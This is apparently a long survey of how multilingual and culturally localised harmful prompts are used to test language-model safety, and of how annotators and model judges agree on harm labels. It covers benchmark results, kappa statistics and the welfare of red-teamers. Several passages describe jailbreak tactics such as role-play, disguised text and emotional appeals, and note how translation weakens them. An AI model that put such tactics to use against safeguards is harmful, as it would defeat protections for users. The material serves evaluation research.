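The main result is a risk score, which is not an unsafe rate. Every prompt has its own list of up to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response contains particular harmful details. Each question has a weight *w* of 1, 2 or 3 for severity, and *y* is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A refusal scores 0, and any other response scores

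100 × Σ*wy* / Σ*w*.

If a list has three questions weighted 1, 2 and 3, a response that contains only the details covered by the first two scores 100 × 3/6 = 50.

The effect of the language can depend on the setting. In an invented example, a model has these average scores:

| | American setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | 40 | 35 |
| Korean | 28 | 26 |

Changing the setting from American to Korean lowers the score by 5 points in English and 2 in Korean, an average of 3.5. Changing the language from English to Korean lowers it by 12 points in the American setting and 9 in the Korean one. A team that tested only translations would see the 12-point drop and might wrongly expect the same drop for prompts about Korea.

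In the real results, the Korean setting lowered the risk score by about 4 points on average. It lowered the score for all 14 models in English and for 11 of them in Korean. On the tasks without local references, using Korean instead of English lowered the score by about 10 points. The language effect was significantly smaller in the Korean setting for two Korean models, K-EXAONE (by 7.7 points) and Kanana 2 (by 7.0 points).

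A model can score lower for reasons other than greater caution. Refusals rose by roughly 7 points in Korean, but some models also refused up to twice as many of the benign control prompts. When they did not refuse, 12 of the 14 models still gave fewer harmful details in Korean, in some cases perhaps because their training data contained less about the subject. For example, one task replaces Groom Lake, the Nevada site better known as Area 51, with South Korea's Anheung test site, and a model trained on less text about Anheung has fewer details to give.

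The attacks themselves may also have become less effective. Red-teamers, who look for ways around a model's safeguards, had refined the prompts against American models, using role-play, disguised text and emotional appeals. Translation or a change of setting can weaken these techniques while leaving the request intact. Lee and colleagues tested this by reducing every prompt to a plain request of one or two sentences. Korean's average effect on compliance rates shrank to 0.9 points and now differed by type of model. Five closed models complied less often in Korean than in English, by 4.5 points on average, while five open models complied more often, by 6.0 points.

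Open models can therefore look safer or less safe in Korean on the same set of harmful aims, depending on whether the tester keeps the tricks. Lee and colleagues point to two other Korean test sets, CAGE and KSAFE-MM, in which culturally adapted prompts drew more harmful responses. A language model generated the CAGE prompts, and KSAFE-MM uses images and new requests about sensitive Korean topics, so neither repeats the careful replacement of names in ROK-FORTRESS.

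### Changing the name and keeping the sentence

Human localisation of thousands of prompts is slow, and language models often refuse to do it. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) avoids both problems by removing the harmful words before translation. A model replaces them with labelled gaps, such as one for an illegal substance, and translates the harmless sentence that remains. It then fills the gaps with generic harmful terms to make a translated prompt, or with real local groups, places or events to make a localised one. The local terms come from an automatically written list for each language.

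They started from 200 prompts in HarmBench, an English safety test, and 500 in another English set, WildGuardMix. They produced versions in 60 and 44 languages respectively, counting English. The unsafe rates for eight open models were:

| Model | HarmBench, translated | HarmBench, localised | WildGuardMix, translated | WildGuardMix, localised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
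| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13.7% | 11.9% | 10.7% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.3% | 2.6% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.5% | 8.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 13.0% | 6.0% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 1.9% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

These averages do not cover exactly the same requests, because the team kept localised versions only where a local name suited the request. In a paired analysis of seven models, localisation lowered the unsafe rate for five models on HarmBench and six on WildGuardMix. Neuwinger and colleagues therefore use localised prompts to cover more kinds of failure rather than as a stronger attack.

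In the main comparison, the model could rephrase the sentence around the local name. The most informative comparison changed only the name, and generic and local versions drew unsafe responses about equally often. The local names therefore had little average effect, and the lower rates in the table may come from the rephrasing or from which prompts received a local version.

However, the two versions often failed on different requests. Of the requests that drew an unsafe response in at least one version, only 40% to 45% did so in both. About 45% of the rest failed only with the local name. A test with only generic names would therefore find about 74 of every 100 failing requests, and adding local names would find the other 26.

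Neuwinger and colleagues say that localised prompts expose failures that translated prompts miss. This is true of the translations they used, but translations with a different generic name might have exposed many of the same failures. They report elsewhere that testing a single set of fillers per sentence misses roughly half of the sentences that can draw an unsafe response. To attribute the extra failures to localisation, one would have to compare the failures exposed by a generic and a local version of each prompt with those exposed by two different generic versions.

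### Literal and localised prompts inside small models

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, made matched pairs of prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected Google translations of Do-Not-Answer, an English set of harmful questions, and then rewrote them to suit local settings and ways of speaking. The team tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters but did not report unsafe rates because it considered AI judges unreliable in these languages.

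Oppong and colleagues calculated how likely the models were to produce one of a list of standard refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry". The average probability was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. In Hausa it rose from 3.57% to 3.95%, and in Amharic it fell from 0.18% to 0.16%. They take the low averages to mean that the models fail to start a refusal in more than 98.8% of cases. This overstates the result, because a model can refuse in words that are not on the list. The comparison between the two versions is more useful and shows almost no difference.

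They also looked at the models' internal activity, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads a prompt. Let *r* be the average activity on harmful English prompts minus the average on harmless ones, which earlier research links to refusal. Let *d* be the same difference in another language. The share of the English pattern that reappears in that language is

100 × (*r* · *d*) / (*r* · *r*),

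where the dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A value of 100 means that the whole pattern reappears, and a negative value means that harmful prompts move the model in the opposite direction.

At the layer the paper reports in detail, the values were below 10% for almost every model and language, for both literal and localised prompts. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27.3% for literal prompts and 27.7% for localised ones. For Hausa in Qwen2.5, the values were 1.0% for literal prompts and −2.2% for localised ones. Localisation made little difference compared with the large loss from switching from English to another language.

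The literal and localised patterns were very similar, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 out of 1. Part of this similarity arises because the method subtracts the same average for harmless prompts from both patterns, so anything unusual about those prompts makes the two results look alike. The findings may not carry over to larger models, since Oppong and colleagues note that models of this size have had no explicit safety training in African languages.

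### Why the matched results disagree

| Comparison | Models and requests | Measure | Translated | Localised | Effect of localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akinode and colleagues, English | 9 models, 100 requests | Unsafe rate | 5.8% | 17.0% | Less safe |
| Akinode and colleagues, African languages | 9 models, 100 requests | Unsafe rate | 15.3% | 20.5% | Less safe |
| Lee and colleagues, English and Korean | 14 models, 670 requests | Risk score | – | 4 points lower | Less harmful detail |
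| Neuwinger and colleagues, HarmBench | 8 models, 200 requests | Unsafe rate | 6.1% | 4.7% | Safer for most models |
| Neuwinger and colleagues, WildGuardMix | 8 models, 500 requests | Unsafe rate | 6.0% | 4.7% | Safer for most models |
| Oppong and colleagues, African languages | 4 models | Probability of a refusal phrase | 1.05% | 1.15% | Almost none |

TukaBench and ROK-FORTRESS disagree most sharply on English prompts. English prompts with an African setting drew more unsafe responses from all nine models in TukaBench, while English prompts with a Korean setting produced lower risk scores for all 14 models in ROK-FORTRESS. Because these prompts were in English, the disagreement is hard to attribute to Korean having far more training text than Yoruba or Chichewa.

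How the teams chose their original prompts could explain both results. JailbreakBench has been public since 2024, and developers may have trained their models to refuse prompts like those in it. The models in TukaBench already refuse 92% of the English originals, so a rewrite has much more room to lower the refusal rate than to raise it. Red-teamers had refined the ROK-FORTRESS prompts until they worked against American models, so almost any change is likely to make them work less well. In both cases, the rewritten prompts would give less extreme results than the originals even if the new country made no difference.

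A team could test this explanation with a placebo, rewriting each prompt with a different American setting (for example, replacing Groom Lake with another site in the United States) and comparing the effect with that of moving the prompt to Korea. Neuwinger and colleagues came closest to this with their fixed-wording test, and they found no average effect of local names.

The measures differ too. A model that agrees to help but knows little about Korean institutions gets a low risk score, although the same response might count as a failure in an unsafe rate. The teams also allowed different amounts of rewriting. Lee's translators replaced names, the Neuwinger team's model could rephrase the sentence around a name, and Akinode's writers could make a request richer and change what it asked for. A matched design differs less from an unmatched one when writers have more freedom.

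### Native prompts without a matching translation

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) compares translated and native prompts in seven South-East Asian languages. The translated part has 600 prompts per language, taken from English safety sets, translated with Google Translate and then post-edited by annotators. The annotators could also make the wording ruder or more natural, so these prompts may differ a little from the English. For the native part, annotators wrote safe and harmful prompts about topics they chose from their own countries, giving 420 to 480 per language. Prompts in a third part ask for content that promotes something considered taboo or unwise in the country. The team built these from templates in English and had translators put them into the local language.

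The main results are for safeguard models, which label a prompt as safe or harmful before another model answers it, so they are not refusal rates. The score rises as a safeguard gets better at ranking harmful prompts above safe ones, with a maximum of 100. Averaged over the 24 systems in the results, the scores were:

| Prompts | English | South-East Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Translated from English sets | 87.9 | 82.5 |
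| Natively written | 94.5 | 88.4 |
| Local taboos | 51.7 | 46.1 |

The native prompts were easier to classify than the translated ones, in both English and the local languages. Tasawong and colleagues explain that the native prompts are clearly safe or clearly harmful, even though they mention local festivals, landmarks or public figures. The gap between English and the local languages was 5 to 6 points in all three parts, so native writing hardly changed the estimated effect of language in this test.

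Tasawong and colleagues interpret the very low scores on local taboos as a sign that safeguards lack knowledge of local norms. Part of the drop may come from how the score is calculated. A safeguard that guesses at random scores roughly the percentage of prompts that are harmful, so random guessing scores lower on a set with fewer harmful prompts. Many of the taboo prompts are labelled "sensitive", which the team counts as safe when testing prompts and as harmful when testing responses. Scores dropped by about 36 points for prompts but only 21 for responses, as one would expect if the labels accounted for some of the difference.

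*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines translated, localised and native material in one set of 45,000 items and gives each model a single vulnerability score per language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 in English, 6 in Thai and 28 in Hungarian (higher is worse). These scores cannot show whether the model is less safe in Hungarian or the Hungarian material is harder. Half of each score comes from multiple-choice questions about recognising harmful content, so it is not a measure of refusals.

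Translation quality also differs between languages. Ning and colleagues checked 500 localised items in each of Bengali and Malay. After correction, 12% of the Bengali items and 3% of the Malay items contained errors, compared with 71% and 36% of unassisted translations by a language model. A comparison between the two languages therefore includes a difference in error rates as well as any difference in topics.

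Native material can also lose some of its local character during selection. Much of LinguaSafe's native material comes from online forums and social media, and Ning and colleagues used two safeguard models to select the harmful posts. If those models detect local taboos as poorly as the safeguards tested in SEA-SafeguardBench, they could discard the kind of posts that an English test lacks.

### The case for native authoring and the case against it

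The best argument for native authoring is that localisation starts from an English list of harms. A translator can adapt a prompt about American exam fraud to Uganda but has no reason to invent a request about a local conflict or form of government that isn't on the list. The new prompts in TukaBench cover such topics, and the annotators for SEA-SafeguardBench wrote 1,338 prompts of their own. The *jeonse* scam in XL-SafetyBench is another example of a local topic.

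Prompts about local harms improve coverage even if the average score stays the same. In the African languages, the adapted and new TukaBench prompts had almost identical unsafe rates, 20.5% and 20.1%. But a developer who wants to fix a model learns more from a failure on a local scam than from another failure on a generic one.

The main objection is that these prompts lack an English counterpart, but writers can produce one. The annotators for SEA-SafeguardBench wrote each prompt in both English and their own language, and the TukaBench writers started in English. English prompts about local matters are realistic in countries such as Nigeria and Uganda, where many people use English every day. They may be less realistic for Thailand or Vietnam.

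Having English counterparts does not make two countries' prompts comparable, because the Thai writers may have chosen more blatant requests than the Vietnamese writers, and translation into English keeps that difference. If so, a model tested only in English would refuse more of the Thai prompts, which would at least reveal the difference. Severity ratings can also help. Ning and colleagues rate every item on a four-level scale, so a tester could compare refusal rates among items of similar severity, although two equally serious requests may still differ in how clearly they show their intent.

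The way teams select native prompts can also bias the comparison. Tasawong and colleagues kept taboo prompts only if a language model had not refused them, and the new TukaBench prompts went through a similar filter. A lower refusal rate on filtered native prompts than on an unfiltered translated set is therefore not evidence that native prompts are more dangerous. For a fairer comparison, a team can report the refusal rate on all its native prompts, including those it rejected, or apply the same filter to the translated set.

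## How far annotators agree on what is harmful

Papers on safety tests often report how far their annotators agreed, but the figures can refer to three different judgements: whether a translation is faithful to its source, whether a prompt is harmful, and whether a model's response is unsafe.

The softened jury prompt asks how to get a doctor's note instead of how to fake one. It is a bad translation, but the prompt is harmless and a helpful response to it is safe. If one annotator judges the translation and another judges the prompt, they will seem to disagree although neither has made a mistake.

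*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) notes that many safety datasets contain both prompts and responses but give only a single safe-or-unsafe label. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri told annotators to label each response by the intent and content of both the prompt and the response. Their "unsafe" label also covers misleading statements, so annotators who disagree about a fact can appear to disagree about safety. Choi and colleagues ask more narrowly whether a model that complied with a prompt would produce harmful content. They count vague requests, educational requests and requests about protecting oneself from a harm as harmless.

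### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who label prompts at random will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much better than chance they do:

κ = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*)

Here *p_o* is the share of prompts on which the annotators agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

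Suppose two annotators agree on 88 of 100 prompts. Their kappa depends on how many prompts they call unsafe.

| | Each calls 50 unsafe | Each calls 90 unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both say unsafe | 44 | 84 |
| Both say safe | 44 | 4 |
| They disagree | 12 | 12 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.76 | 0.33 |

In the right-hand column, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

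The low kappa in the right-hand column reflects a real weakness, even though the annotators agree on 88 prompts in both columns. Each annotator in the right-hand column calls ten prompts safe, but they agree on only four of these. If the check is meant to find the few harmless prompts in a harmful set, they are doing it badly. Had each called six prompts safe, with no overlap, they would still have agreed on 88 prompts, but kappa would have been slightly negative.

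Sets such as MultiJail consist almost entirely of harmful prompts, so even competent annotators can get a low kappa on them. Adding benign control prompts will raise the kappa even if the annotators' judgement doesn't improve. Kappas from balanced sets and harmful sets therefore can't be compared directly. Publishing the counts, as in the table, avoids this problem.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among three or more annotators, and calculates chance agreement from all their labels together. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing labels, and can count a disagreement between neighbouring points on a scale as smaller than one between distant points.

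The last feature is useful because harm is often a matter of degree. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators rated prompts on a four-point scale from safe to harmful. Across 945 pairs of ratings, annotators who disagreed usually chose neighbouring points. A yes-or-no label would hide some of these differences and turn others into full disagreements, depending on where the team sets the cutoff.

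### Near-perfect agreement in AfriGuard

For AfriGuard, three native speakers per language labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe. Azime and colleagues report an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.985, with all three annotators agreeing on 98.8% of prompts. The lowest kappa was 0.947, in Oromo. In Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu it was 1.000, meaning the annotators agreed on all of the roughly 2,000 prompts in each language.

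The set's design makes high agreement likely, because Grok 3 wrote each prompt to be either safe or unsafe and the annotators mostly had to identify which was intended. Half the prompts are meant to be safe, which keeps chance agreement near 50%.

Azime and colleagues also report agreement only after a review. Where agreement was low, they told the annotators so and asked them to recheck their labels, without saying which prompts were in dispute. Withholding that information was sensible, because it kept annotators from simply switching to a colleague's answer. But an annotator who knows that agreement is too low has a reason to drop an unusual judgement and choose the answer that others will probably give.

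The 0.985 therefore measures agreement on the final labels, and probably overstates how often three new annotators working independently would agree. This agreement still makes the set useful for measuring over-refusal, because a developer whose model refuses the safe prompts can't easily blame doubtful labels. The figure is not evidence about the translations, because the annotators labelled the English prompts.

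The agreement on harm categories is harder to believe. Annotators chose the most apparent of ten categories for each prompt, and Azime and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt can fall under several. The average kappa was still 0.977, and in Wolof it was 1.000. Grok 3 had written each scenario for a particular category, which may have made the choice easier, but perfect agreement on overlapping categories suggests that the review produced much of the agreement.

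### People and models judging responses

When a language model is the judge, researchers usually check a sample of its labels against human labels. Deng and colleagues reported an early result in 2023, a kappa of 0.86 between human evaluators and GPT-4 in their pilot study. Both read machine translations of the responses, so if a translation turned a harmful answer into a harmless one, both would have mislabelled it and their agreement would have stayed high.

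A kappa measured on one set of responses may not hold for another set with fewer unsafe ones. For example, if a judge labels 95% of safe responses and 95% of unsafe responses correctly, and a human checker makes no mistakes, the kappa between them is 0.90 when half the responses are unsafe but about 0.63 when only 5% are.

| True unsafe rate | Unsafe rate the judge reports | Kappa with the human |
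|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.0% | 0.88 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.26 |

In the pilot, average unsafe rates ranged from about 11% in languages with plenty of training text to 55% in those with little. On the full MultiJail set, GPT-3.5-turbo's unsafe rate in English was only 0.63%. If GPT-4 had labelled many safe English responses as unsafe, the reported rate would have been higher, so it can't have made that mistake often, but the pilot's kappa could not have guaranteed this.

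*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* reports a more recent check, in which two of its authors labelled 300 responses, 30 in each of ten languages. Their labels matched GPT-5.2's on 93.2% and 96.6% of responses, with kappas of 0.80 and 0.83. The paper's breakdown by language gives different overall kappas, 0.82 and 0.93.

The figures for single languages are too noisy to rank the languages. In Chinese, one evaluator had a kappa of 0.56 with the judge and the other had 0.90. With 30 responses, of which perhaps five are unsafe, missing one unsafe response lowers a perfect kappa to 0.87, and missing two lowers it to 0.71.

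Agreement was nonetheless lower where native speakers had read the responses. The average kappa was about 0.75 in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, compared with 0.91 in the six languages where the evaluation used Google Translate. This could be chance, or native speakers may notice things that disappear in translation, in which case checking a judge on translated responses overstates its reliability.

Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 9,450 responses. Fleiss' kappa among the three models was 0.75 overall, ranging from 0.66 in Javanese to 0.80 in Korean, with English at 0.78.

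Changing the judge also changed the scores. When Claude replaced GPT-5.2, the unsafe rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 28.8% to 32.7% for a Grok model. When Gemini was the judge, GPT-4o-mini's rate rose by 1.3 points, while the rates of the Grok and DeepSeek models fell by about one point each. Both replacements rated the one OpenAI model unsafe more often than OpenAI's own judge did. This fits earlier findings that judges favour models from their own family, although a single model is weak evidence.

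These changes are large compared with the effect of correcting the worst translations in the same study. A team that pays for careful translation but relies on one unchecked judge may leave the larger problem unfixed.

Some disagreements between judges come from different ideas of what a safe response is. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared how models scored English responses on six criteria. The scores were generally closer on violence. On advice in regulated fields, Claude Haiku labelled most responses unsafe because it applied the rule that a language model should not give such advice at all. A clearer instruction might resolve that disagreement, but reading the responses more accurately would not.

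A model used as a judge may also fail to return a judgement. When Azime and colleagues tested candidate judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed or was blocked on 5% of the unsafe prompts in English and 36% of those in African languages. For Claude Fable 5 the figures were 63% and 71%, while GPT-5.6 Sol almost never failed. A team that leaves out the missing judgements will be comparing different sets of prompts in different languages, and the excluded prompts are probably the most alarming ones.

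Human reviewers accepted most of the chosen judge's labels, but the reported figures are raw percentages, which, unlike kappas, don't correct for chance agreement. Approving a label is also an easier test than producing one independently, because an unsure reviewer may accept the judge's answer.

### The same content in different countries

Most checks of agreement use a few annotators from one place. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more ratings than usual to study who disagrees with whom. Raters judged conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. A pool of 173 raters in the United States and India provided 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations. Another 123 American raters each judged the same 350 conversations.

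Aroyo and colleagues treat the differences between groups as diversity to preserve rather than as bias. They still discarded the work of 32 raters who appeared careless, including some who had finished suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label.

Their results also show that the group that seems to agree most can depend on the measure. Among the American raters, Latino raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, the family of measures that includes kappa, but white raters agreed most by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. One possible reason, suggested by the worked example, is that a group that gives most conversations the same label will show high agreement until the measure corrects for chance.

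A larger analysis followed in 2026. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both the demographics of the raters and where they came from. DICES was one of them. They assigned raters to cultural zones, which group countries by their answers to the World Values Survey, and modelled the rating *H* that rater *i* gives to item *j* as

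*H_ij* = *β_0* + *β_C* · *C_i* + *u_i* + *v_j* + *ε_ij*.

The first term is a baseline, *C_i* is the rater's cultural zone, *u_i* is how strict that rater is in general, *v_j* is how harmful raters find the item, and *ε_ij* is whatever remains. If cultural zones matter, including them should improve the model's fit.

Differences between zones were significant in six of the eight datasets, but accounting for zone reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only about 5% on average. Accounting for age, gender and ethnicity together reduced it by a similar amount. Most of the variation in strictness is therefore between people within the same zone. *PluriHarms* (2026), which used only American annotators, likewise found that harm ratings depend on the person as well as the prompt.

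The 5% may understate the role of culture, because the equation gives each zone a single level of strictness. A zone that is stricter about insults to religion and more lenient about alcohol could look average. Saakyan and colleagues also examined individual items and estimated that about 10% are culturally sensitive. A team that ignored culture would probably label these items safe, although people in some part of the world consider them unsafe.

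The eight datasets cover chatbot conversations, generated images and offensive language, so the 10% may not apply to prompts about theft or weapons. It could be higher for a test built around local taboos.

Annotators disagreed about some of the taboo prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench, even though each country's annotators judged only their own country's material. Tasawong and colleagues had four annotators label each prompt and response. They show agreement as a chart of which labels annotators confused, and don't give a kappa. Agreement was strong on "safe" and "harmful", notably lower on "sensitive", and lower for responses than for prompts. For example, some annotators considered criticism of the Thai royal family safe and others considered it unsafe.

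The final label was "sensitive" for 1,576 of the 3,010 taboo prompts (52%) and for 33% of the responses. An item could get this label because most annotators chose it or because no label had a majority. The paper's main text describes a choice between safe and unsafe, but the annotators' guide also includes "sensitive" as an option. The guide is probably right, because four people choosing at random between two labels would tie only 37.5% of the time. Many annotators must therefore have chosen "sensitive" themselves, so the 52% is not a disagreement rate.

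The annotators were also a narrow group. All were students at leading universities who had passed an English test, and they may judge the monarchy or religion differently from older or less educated people in their countries. Only three of the 50 spoke Filipino, so it is unclear who gave the fourth label for the Philippines.

### Mistakes, norms and majority voting

Majority voting works well when annotators disagree because of mistakes. If three annotators each label 90% of prompts correctly and their mistakes are independent, the majority label will be correct 97% of the time. With five annotators, this rises to 99%.

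When disagreement reflects different norms, extra votes only make the larger group's view look more certain. Suppose 80% of people in one country and 20% of people in another consider a response unsafe, and one rater in ten comes from the first country. The expected share of "unsafe" votes is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%. In a large pool, the majority label will almost always be "safe", and adding raters won't change that unless the mix of countries changes. When norms differ like this, the team should publish a label for each country, or at least the share of votes.

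Both kinds of disagreement can occur in the same set, and a team can try to separate them. It can show annotators the same prompts again a few weeks later, since careless answers are more likely to change than convictions. It can check whether disagreement is related to annotators' country or age. It can also ask annotators for their reasons, which may show that they read an instruction differently and need a clearer one. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* proposes inferring each annotator's implicit rules from the labels they have already given, which requires no extra work from them.

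Some teams require unanimity instead of a majority. Choi and colleagues drop a prompt if either of two annotators in a country considers it harmless. For *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a test for image generators, two student researchers judged whether each proposed harm was harmful in the target culture. Their kappa was 0.73, and the test includes only the harms that both accepted.

Requiring all annotators to agree that a prompt is harmful keeps doubtful prompts out of a test, but it also removes many of the local topics that make native prompts worth writing. If 70% of people in a country consider a prompt harmful, two random annotators will both accept it only 49% of the time, so its inclusion depends largely on which annotators review it.

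An intermediate label keeps such prompts in the set but can hide why they received it. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a later project by the SEA-SafeguardBench team, had a language model rate each item ten times on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful) and labelled items with an average between 0.33 and 0.66 "sensitive". Ten ratings of 0.5 produce the same label as five ratings of 0 and five of 1, although the first item is mildly sensitive and the second is disputed. The ratings also all come from one model, so their variation may not match how people's opinions divide. Native speakers who checked samples judged 8.24% of them poor in both writing and labelling.

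The handling of disputed prompts can matter as much to a refusal test as the method of translation. Suppose annotators disagree about 12% of the prompts, and a model refuses 95% of the undisputed ones and 50% of the disputed ones. Its refusal rate is 89.6% on the full set and 95% without the disputed prompts. A team can compare languages using only the undisputed prompts, where refusal is clearly the right response. To learn how a model behaves in one country, the team should also keep the disputed prompts and report the refusal rate on them separately, since people there disagree about what the model should do.

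## Effects on the people who read, edit and write harmful prompts

Every human check described so far requires someone to read requests for phishing emails, ethnic abuse or advice on suicide. How much each person reads depends on the method the team chooses and how many speakers share the work.

### Exposure by route

For 300 harmful prompts of 20 words each, the work in one language takes roughly the following number of hours. These estimates use the same working speeds and guesses as the earlier budgets and assume that the spot check takes one minute per prompt.

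| Route | Harmful prompts people read | Harmful prompts people write | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw machine translation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spot check of 10% | 30 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Post-editing | 300 | Corrections only | 6 to 30 |
| Human translation from scratch | 300 | 300 | 17 |
| Post-editing of localised prompts | 300 | Corrections and local details | 35 to 50 |
| Native authoring, with a second reader | 300 | 300 | 100 |

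Each role also involves a different kind of work. A spot checker only has to recognise a bad translation. An editor has to compare the original prompt with the machine translation and, if the translation is softer, make it harmful again. A native author has to work out what a local fraudster or bigot would ask for.

The load on each person is

*N* × *h* × *r* / *k*,

where *N* is the number of prompts, *h* the share that are harmful, *r* the number of people who read each prompt and *k* the number of people who share the work. For AfriGuard, Azime and colleagues had three annotators per language label about 2,000 prompts, half of them unsafe, so each annotator read about 2,000 × 0.5 × 3 / 3 = 1,000 harmful ones. With a pool of 30 people, the team could have collected the same three labels per prompt and shown each person only 100 harmful ones. Checking the translations adds a second reading,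 this time in the annotator's own language.

A parallel set contains as many prompts in Wolof as in German, but a team can hire far fewer Wolof translators, so each of them handles more harmful prompts. If one of 20 editors leaves, the others each take on about 5% more work, but if one of two leaves, the other's work doubles. An editor in a small pool may therefore feel unable to use the right to stop.

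### Why two DeepMind surveys disagree

The AI company DeepMind surveyed raters in two projects and got very different results. In the first, described in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), contractors judged whether text written by language models was toxic, meaning rude or hateful enough to drive people out of a discussion. They also reported whether the task harmed their well-being more than similar tasks without such language. The survey question appeared after their first 100 annotations, or at the start if they were returning to the task, and then about every 2 hours and 45 minutes of work.

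Based on each annotator's worst answer, 30.2% said "much more", 32.1% said "a bit more", 26.4% reported about the same effect and 11.3% reported less. The paper doesn't give the number of respondents, but these percentages fit 53 people, divided 16, 17, 14 and 6.

In the second project, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot called Sparrow to follow 23 rules (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). Some raters tried to make Sparrow break a rule, and 12 of 533 completed surveys (2.3%) reported a worse effect than similar tasks without harmful language. Other raters judged whether Sparrow had broken a rule in finished conversations, and 13 of 209 (6.2%) reported a worse effect.

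The figures differ partly because the 2021 figure counts annotators who ever gave a bad answer, while the 2.3% is a share of surveys. If each survey independently has a 2.3% chance of a bad answer, an annotator who completes five has an 11% chance (1 − 0.977⁵) of giving at least one. Reaching 62.3% this way would take about 42 surveys, or over 100 hours of work.

The 2021 annotators probably worked far fewer hours than that. They rated 300 texts from each of eight model settings, plus another 400 texts for a comparison of dialects, and at least three people rated each text. That averages about 170 ratings for each of the 49 annotators in the pool, or perhaps a few hours' work. So the counting method exaggerates the contrast but can't explain most of it.

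The content probably matters more. In two Sparrow pilots with 120 raters, 106 said they had seen no harmful language. If the same share applied to the 533 surveys, only about 62 came from people who had seen any, and 12 would be roughly 19% of those. The low figure may therefore largely reflect how seldom Sparrow said anything upsetting. In conversations that tested a rule, Sparrow broke it about 8% of the time, and some of the "harm" rules, such as not pretending to have a body, are unlikely to distress anyone when broken. Welbl and colleagues, however, deliberately picked more of the texts that software had scored as toxic, although they limited these to 30% of the total.

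Glaese and colleagues suggest that raters also benefited from a mix of harmful and harmless rules and from being free to skip tasks, but they note that they have not tested this. The 2021 annotators could divide their time between this task and others or drop it altogether, and some dropped it. Sparrow's raters could skip a single rule or conversation without penalty, which is a smaller step than giving up the task.

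The difference between the two Sparrow tasks is more relevant to translation. Raters who read conversations complained more often than those who provoked the chatbot, by about 2.7 standard errors if the answers are independent. Readers could skip a conversation only after reading it, and two of them mentioned skipping one about sexual content because it made them uncomfortable. Translation editors similarly have to read a prompt to find out what it contains. Neither project involved translation, so applying the result to editors is an inference. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that inventing harmful text is always harder on people than reading it.

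### Longer work and more personal content

The DeepMind surveys cover short projects. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) covers people who do such work as a job. It surveyed 67 content moderators, data labellers and red-teamers in mid-2023 and interviewed 22. Forty-one of the 67 handled content for 30 to 40 hours a week, and at least half had encountered each of the main categories of harmful material.

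Respondents rated their sleep between "fair" and "good" on average, and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. Those with more hours of exposure tended to sleep worse, with a correlation of 0.36 for weekly hours and 0.43 for hours worked without a break. These account for about 13% and 18% of the variation in sleep. The survey can't establish that exposure caused the worse sleep. It may also understate the harm, because the researchers recruited through employers and personal contacts and probably missed many people who had quit.

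The interviews suggest a form of distress specific to writing harmful prompts. Zhang and colleagues describe moral injury, the distress people feel when they act against their own values. They found that red-teamers could feel worse about themselves the better they were at making a model misbehave. One red-teamer read white supremacist blogs to learn the language used there. A native author asked to write realistic ethnic abuse might have to do the same.

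Another red-teamer worked from a prepared list of prompts and found it reassuring not to have thought them up. Post-editors also have this distance, because someone else wrote the request and a machine translated it. They may lose some of it when they have to restore the harmful content of a softened prompt.

One AURA interviewee also said that people who become hardened to harmful content can lose some of their judgement. If that happened to editors, it would damage the test too, because their job is to notice when a request has become milder.

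Harmful text can be harder to bear when it is about the reader. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities. Many employers and relatives consider people from these universities inferior to those from the prestigious universities in Seoul. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot produce that stereotype and answered psychological questionnaires before and after.

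| Measure | Change | Size of change (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
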